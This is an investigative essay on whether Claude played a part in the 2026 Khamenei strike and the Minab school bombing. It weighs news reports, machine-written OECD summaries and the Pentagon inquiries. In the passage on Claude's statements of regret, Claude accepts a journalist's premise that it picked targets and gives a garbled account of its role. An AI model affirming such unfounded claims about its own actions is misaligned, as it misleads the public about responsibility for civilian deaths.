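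The claim looks more official in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The monitor collects news articles about harm involving AI and publishes machine-written summaries of them. OECD's *AI-Orchestrated Strike Kills Iranian Leader in Tehran* (2026), dated 1 March, says that Palantir's Gotham, Claude and Anduril's platforms "orchestrated" the operation and "autonomously" combined intelligence, disabled defences and directed drone strikes. Xia's article features the same three companies and the same drones, so the summary probably derives from it or from a copy, in which case it isn't a second source. The page labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view.

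Two later entries in the same monitor describe the killing differently. OECD's *AI-Driven Surveillance Enables Assassination of Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026), from 3 March, attributes it to Israeli and American intelligence agencies that had spent years hacking Tehran's cameras and analysing the data. The summary in OECD's *AI-Powered Surveillance Breaches Lead to Security Risks and Assassinations* (2026), from June, credits Israeli intelligence with using AI on surveillance footage. Neither summary names Claude. The monitor also classed the AI's task as planning and reasoning in the 1 March entry, but as recognising objects and making predictions in the 3 March entry. The OECD source for Claude's role is therefore only the first of three automatic summaries, written before most of the reporting on how Khamenei was found.

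### How the CIA and Israel found him

The New York Times gave the first detailed account, citing people familiar with the operation. The CIA had tracked Khamenei for months and had grown more confident about where he stayed and how he moved. It then learned that senior officials would meet on Saturday morning at a leadership compound in central Tehran, and that Khamenei would be there. The CIA passed this information to Israel, which combined it with its own intelligence. According to i24NEWS's *CIA intel on Khamenei's location helped Israel time the strike*, the Times reported that the two governments adjusted the timing of the attack as a result. They had planned to strike at night but moved it to daylight.

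Nasha Niva's *How the US and Israel located Ayatollah Khamenei* (2026) relays the BBC's account that the crucial intelligence arrived only hours before the strike. The US and Israel had been waiting months for such a gathering, and they also knew where other military and intelligence officials were meeting at the same time.

In a slightly different account, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed on the date a week ahead, around a meeting that Khamenei held routinely. The accounts could both be right if the governments chose the Saturday in advance and settled the hour once the CIA had confirmed who would attend. If Axios is right about the routine, predicting where he would be that morning took less analysis than the stories about AI imply, because planners already had a good guess and needed to confirm it.

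Khamenei seems to have made himself an easier target. *What we know about Khamenei's killing one week on* (Bar, 2026) suggests that he may have expected any attempt on his life to come at night, and more talks with the United States were scheduled. The air strike destroyed the compound and killed him, his wife and other top officials. Axios reported that the bombs were Israeli. Four months later, *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (Williams, 2026) still described it as an Israeli strike based on US intelligence, and said it hit the government complex off Pasteur Street that housed Khamenei's home and offices.

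### The hacked cameras

The sourced accounts do describe the use of AI, but by Israel. The Financial Times reported that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras. Berman's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* reports that the Israeli military used algorithms to analyze the data and build "pattern-of-life" models of top bodyguards, meaning records of their normal routines. The CIA had a human source. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* cites two anonymous sources who described the hacked cameras to the Associated Press, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation.

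The News International's *WSJ report sheds light on operation against Khamenei* (2026) reports that Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and sent the encrypted images to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. The Israelis watched the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials arrive for work near Pasteur Street. The Pakistani newspaper credits this to the Wall Street Journal, while other outlets credit the Financial Times. The mistake is easy to make, but it could lead a reader to believe that one newspaper had reported both that algorithms tracked Khamenei and that the military used Claude. The article appeared on 5 March, too late to have started the claim about Claude, though it could have helped the claim spread.

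Nobody has published the Israeli models, but the general method is simple. Software recognises a car or a face and logs the time and place. After enough months, the log shows which guards work when a particular official is present. Sighting one of those guards then changes the odds that the official is there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts think Khamenei is equally likely to be at the complex or away on a given morning. One driver's car is there on 90 percent of the mornings when Khamenei is and 15 percent of those when he isn't. Seeing the car multiplies the odds that he is there by 0.90/0.15 = 6, which raises the probability from 50 to about 86 percent. Seeing a second car with the same record would raise it to about 97 percent if the two drivers' movements were independent given Khamenei's location. They probably aren't, since both drivers follow the same duty roster and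 a drill or a decoy would bring out both cars, so the second sighting adds less. A human source who knows about the meeting doesn't depend on the roster, which helps explain why the CIA's information mattered so much even to a country with access to the cameras.

This kind of tracking uses computer vision and statistics. i24NEWS's *Israel used AI and hacked cameras to track Khamenei before strike* reasonably calls it "AI", but the term makes the story easy to confuse with the reports about Claude. By 2 or 3 March, someone following the news could have read that AI had tracked Khamenei and that the military's AI was Claude. Both statements had some basis, but they referred to different software and mostly to different countries.

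### Whose AI it would have been

The best argument against the claim is how the allies divided the targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (30 March 2026) describes American and Israeli commanders doing this before the war. They had to discuss who would strike missile batteries, bases and nuclear sites, but it was clear from the outset that Israel would hunt Iran's leaders. The AI platform in the headline is Israel's own. The Israeli military said it had killed more than 250 senior officials besides Khamenei by the time of the article.

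The reports about Claude concern its use by the US military, and the Journal's list of tasks concerns CENTCOM. The CIA supplied the intelligence on Khamenei, and Israel dropped the bombs. Even if Claude had helped pick all 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day, that wouldn't show it had any role in picking a target that Israel struck. The usual argument that Claude helped kill Khamenei is that the US military used Claude and he died in the attack, which leaves out that Israel carried out the strike on him.

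An American could still have used Claude while tracking Khamenei, most likely at the CIA. Anthropic and Palantir had offered Claude to US intelligence agencies since 2024, and months of tracking produce many reports to translate, search and summarise. But the Palantir environment that the companies announced was limited to information classified up to "secret", and the government normally classifies information from a human source near a foreign leader above that level. No public account reports that the CIA used Claude in its part of this operation.

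CENTCOM's staff might also have used Claude when the attack moved from night to morning. A change like that affects the orders for hundreds of aircraft, and a language model could help staff rewrite the plan faster to meet a deadline. In that case The Algemeiner's headline about timing would be partly right, by coincidence. This is only a guess, and any such use would have come after the CIA had learned where Khamenei was going to be.

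No identified person with knowledge of the operation has publicly said that anyone used Claude to find Khamenei. The people who described the search to the Times and the Financial Times were also anonymous, so their accounts could be incomplete. Intelligence agencies also have reasons to hide some methods and advertise others. But the sources volunteered the hacked cameras, the algorithms and the existence of a human source, which all seem more sensitive than the use of a commercial language model that Pentagon officials were discussing in public.

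## The Minab school strike and the suspicion that Claude chose the target

On the morning that Khamenei died, an American missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Within a week a news site blamed an AI system, and by the middle of March some accounts named Claude. Later evidence points to an old mistake in an American intelligence record, which people had several chances to correct. But the Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so how much its software contributed is still partly unknown.

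### The strike and the outdated record

The most detailed early account is a Washington Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45 a.m. local time, an hour into the war, as parents were hurrying to fetch their children. One father said he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit, so the official time may be too early.

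President Trump at first blamed Iran. But weapons experts identified a Tomahawk cruise missile in a video of a strike beside the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the investigation said officers at CENTCOM had created the target coordinates from outdated data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the military, and still labelled the school as a military target.

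The building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which still occupied part of the same block. The Times concluded from satellite images that the school was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The Post dated the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to some time between mid-2015 and early 2016, so the label was about ten years out of date. In those years the watchtowers disappeared, the walls turned blue and pink, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The school had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

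It is less clear what the planners thought they were hitting. One person told the Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether officials had mistaken the school for it. A third recalled "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

Each location in the DIA's target database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. The agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence directorate. The Times reported that when DIA data is old, officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It also reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which may help explain why nobody had corrected the entry.

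### Why the death counts differ

Reports give at least six different figures:

| Figure | Whom it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| At least 175 | Everyone killed | Iranian state media, as reported on 11 March |
| 168 | Everyone killed | Iranian authorities in early March, and Amnesty International |
| 168 children and 14 adults | Everyone killed, 182 in all | Iranian state media, as reported in the summer |
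| 156, including 120 pupils | Everyone killed, including a fetus | The Iranian prosecutor |
| 157 | Everyone killed | A UN mission, as reported in October |
| 123 | Children only | News reports in September |

The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* gives the prosecutor's breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. This is the most detailed count and is close to the UN mission's. The figures above 170 mostly date from the first weeks.

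Some of the confusion comes from mixing up the number of children killed with the total number of victims. One count puts the total at 168, while another, relayed by Egypt Independent, puts the number of children alone at 168. Many reports also call the Minab school a girls' school, though the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

### How Claude came under suspicion

The earliest report to blame AI seems to have come from This Week in Worcester, a local news site in Massachusetts. AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* dates the report to 6 March and summarises its theory that an AI program had flagged the school's position from old, archived intelligence. The story spread with varying degrees of confidence. The headline on the discussion forum Hacker News was *AI Error May Have Contributed to Girl's School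 Bombing in Iran*, while a summary posted by apolloartemis, in *AI System Error Likely Caused U.S. Missile Strike on Iranian Girls' School*, presented the theory as almost certain.

The theory was right that the intelligence was old, five days before the Times reported it. But old data doesn't show that AI caused the error, since officers working by hand from the same database would have sent the missile to the same place.

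On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the military had used AI, "including the use of Maven Smart System", to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had then verified it (Jacobs, Ansari, Crow et al., 2026). They also asked whether the department would investigate the strike as a possible war crime. The letter doesn't mention Claude or Anthropic, though people sometimes cite it as part of the case against Claude. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request a few days earlier.

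The OECD's incident monitor, whose summaries are machine-written, went much further. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 18 March, states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the error. The monitor's reason for including the entry partly concerns Anthropic's refusal to allow unrestricted military use, so the underlying news article may have been about the contract dispute. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), added in June, says Claude was "reportedly involved" but that it is uncertain how it was used.

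The AI Incident Database, a separate catalogue, lists Maven and Claude as "alleged implicated AI systems" in *Incident 1492*. Its two supporting articles are the Post's story and Kevin Baker's essay in The Guardian. The Post says that Claude partly powered the US version of Maven, but also quotes a former senior defence official who warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI had anything to do with the school. Baker argues that Claude didn't choose the school. The entry therefore records an allegation without adding evidence for it, although a machine-generated classification on the same page gives "AI" as the main cause.

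### Claude's statements of regret

Some people have treated Claude's own words as a kind of confession. The New Republic reports that the journalist Shane Harris told an audience in Amsterdam that he had asked Claude how it felt about the US military using it to select targets. In the answer Harris read out, Claude called this "genuinely troubling", described itself as part of a system that generated coordinates for air strikes, and linked those strikes to the deaths of more than 170 children at a school in Tehran.

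The public version of Claude has no record of how anyone used Claude on a classified network, because the military's copy ran separately. Its answers about the war come from its training text, web searches or the user. Harris's question already contained the claim that the military was using Claude to select targets, and the model accepted it.

The New Republic points out that the school was in Minab, a 16-hour drive from Tehran, and that many of the dead were adults. One would expect such errors from a garbled version of the news coverage. But an accurate answer or a denial would have been no better as evidence.

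The magazine then makes a similar mistake. It refers to "the missiles [Claude] directs" and ends by suggesting that the military accepted Claude's data without checking it that morning. It gives no source for either claim. According to the Times, CENTCOM officers created the coordinates from DIA data.

### What officials, Baker and the companies say

The New York Times reported that the investigators examined whether AI models or data-crunching programs were to blame. Officials said the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and thought it was probably a common human error. The newspaper also reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

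These officials were describing preliminary findings less than two weeks after the strike. But the Pentagon was openly fighting with Anthropic at the time, so Claude was an obvious choice for anyone there who wanted to shift the blame. The officials apparently didn't blame it, which makes their account somewhat more credible.

A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who described the compound as a "deliberate" target, meaning one that staff choose in advance. They said it had probably been on a list the United States had built over decades. People would normally have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear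 whether anyone did.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search would have turned up the school. That would be true only if someone had asked the software to check and given it access to the right sources. A language model working only from the DIA's record would have had the same wrong label as everyone else.

In the best-known explanation, Baker writes that "people failed to update a database", and that others built a process fast enough to make that failure lethal. In his view, the discussion of Claude distracted from both, and from the decision to start the war. The school was on Google Maps, but he thinks nobody was going to search for it at a pace of 1,000 decisions an hour.

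The first half of his explanation has held up well. The second half needs qualifying, because the 1,000 decisions were only an exercise goal. The missile also struck early on the first day, so staff had almost certainly approved the target before the bombing began. Baker also exaggerates when he writes that nobody was arguing about Maven, since House members had asked about it by name in their letter two weeks before.

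Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, though it may also know more than most about what Maven did.

Amodei's answer was more guarded. In a Bloomberg interview in June, he called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he didn't know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). This is believable, since Anthropic can't see the military's prompts. He also said the use didn't violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. That is how the process is supposed to work, but Amodei was in no position to know how carefully anyone had reviewed this target.

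### The investigation since March

The military opened another, independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The investigation's findings reached CENTCOM in April. Egypt Independent reports that an official blamed the delay after that on the need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

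The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account of leaks in July. Three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development platform also contained alerts about the old intelligence.

On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Eleven days later Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to Hegseth that one analyst had reportedly raised concerns about the site as early as 2019, yet the military had continued to revalidate it as a target. He asked how analysts are supposed to report such doubts and who still had to sign off on the investigation's report,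 but he asked nothing about AI.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators had found two central failures: a missed note from an analyst, and systems that didn't exchange information. In September, Outlook India wrote that the investigators had also cited stale satellite imagery and a reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Officials had said in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. The two statements are compatible if people made the original mistake and then trusted software that passed it on. But "AI-assisted targeting" could refer to anything in Maven, and outsiders can't tell which part the investigators meant without seeing their report.

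In October, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that the unpublished inquiry left AI's role unresolved. It also reports that a UN mission had found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. On 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

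### Three ways Claude could have contributed

Claude could have proposed the school as a target, repeated the outdated record in a summary, or helped speed up the process so much that nobody checked. The evidence for each possibility is quite different.

Claude almost certainly didn't put the school on the target list. If an analyst was already questioning the site in 2019, as Kaine writes, it was on the list at least five years before Palantir added Claude to its platform. The former official who spoke to the Post would have been surprised if the site hadn't already been on a list. The Post reported that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and it couldn't establish whether the school was among them, but that report came in March, before the 2019 warning became public.

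Software could still have drawn planners' attention to an entry already in the database. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites media reports that Maven had adopted the wrong classification without checking it. If both reports are right, a planner who asked Maven for the Revolutionary Guards' naval sites would have got the school with the rest of the base. As with Maven's other suggestions, that wouldn't show that Claude had produced the list.

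A language model used in Maven also wasn't necessarily Claude. A government legal brief revealed in June that the Pentagon was using xAI's Grok there for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. Claude seems to have been the only leading model available on the classified networks on 28 February, so this probably doesn't affect claims about that day, but it does affect claims about later strikes.

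Claude may have repeated the DIA's mistaken record in a summary, but there is no direct evidence for or against this. Albergotti describes Claude's work in Maven as scanning and summarising relevant documents, so an analyst could have asked it about the Minab compound. If the DIA's record was among the documents, an accurate summary would have called the school a military building. CENTCOM already had this error directly from the DIA, but the summary might have seemed to confirm it.

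If the analyst's note was in a system that Maven couldn't reach, Claude had no way of finding it. Otherwise, a summary might have left the note out, or somebody might have read it there in time to stop the strike.

**Speeding up the process.** This possibility has the most support, although nearly all of it concerns Maven or the campaign as a whole. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the operation, older targets may not have received an updated review. Another thought the volume of data could have overwhelmed the staff. CNN's sources similarly cited expediency, and the investigators made much the same point if they did blame reliance on AI-assisted targeting.

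Two people told the Post for its 11 March story that pairing Claude with Maven had sped up the campaign, so Claude may have added to the pressure on reviewers. But the wrong label had gone uncorrected for about ten years, most of them before Claude or the war could have hurried anyone, and the military had revalidated the target after an analyst questioned it. CNN reported that the software also displayed warnings, which officials chose to ignore. Claude would bear some indirect responsibility if those officials skipped the check because their target list was longer than they could have produced without it. No public account gives the length of that list or the number of people who had to check it.
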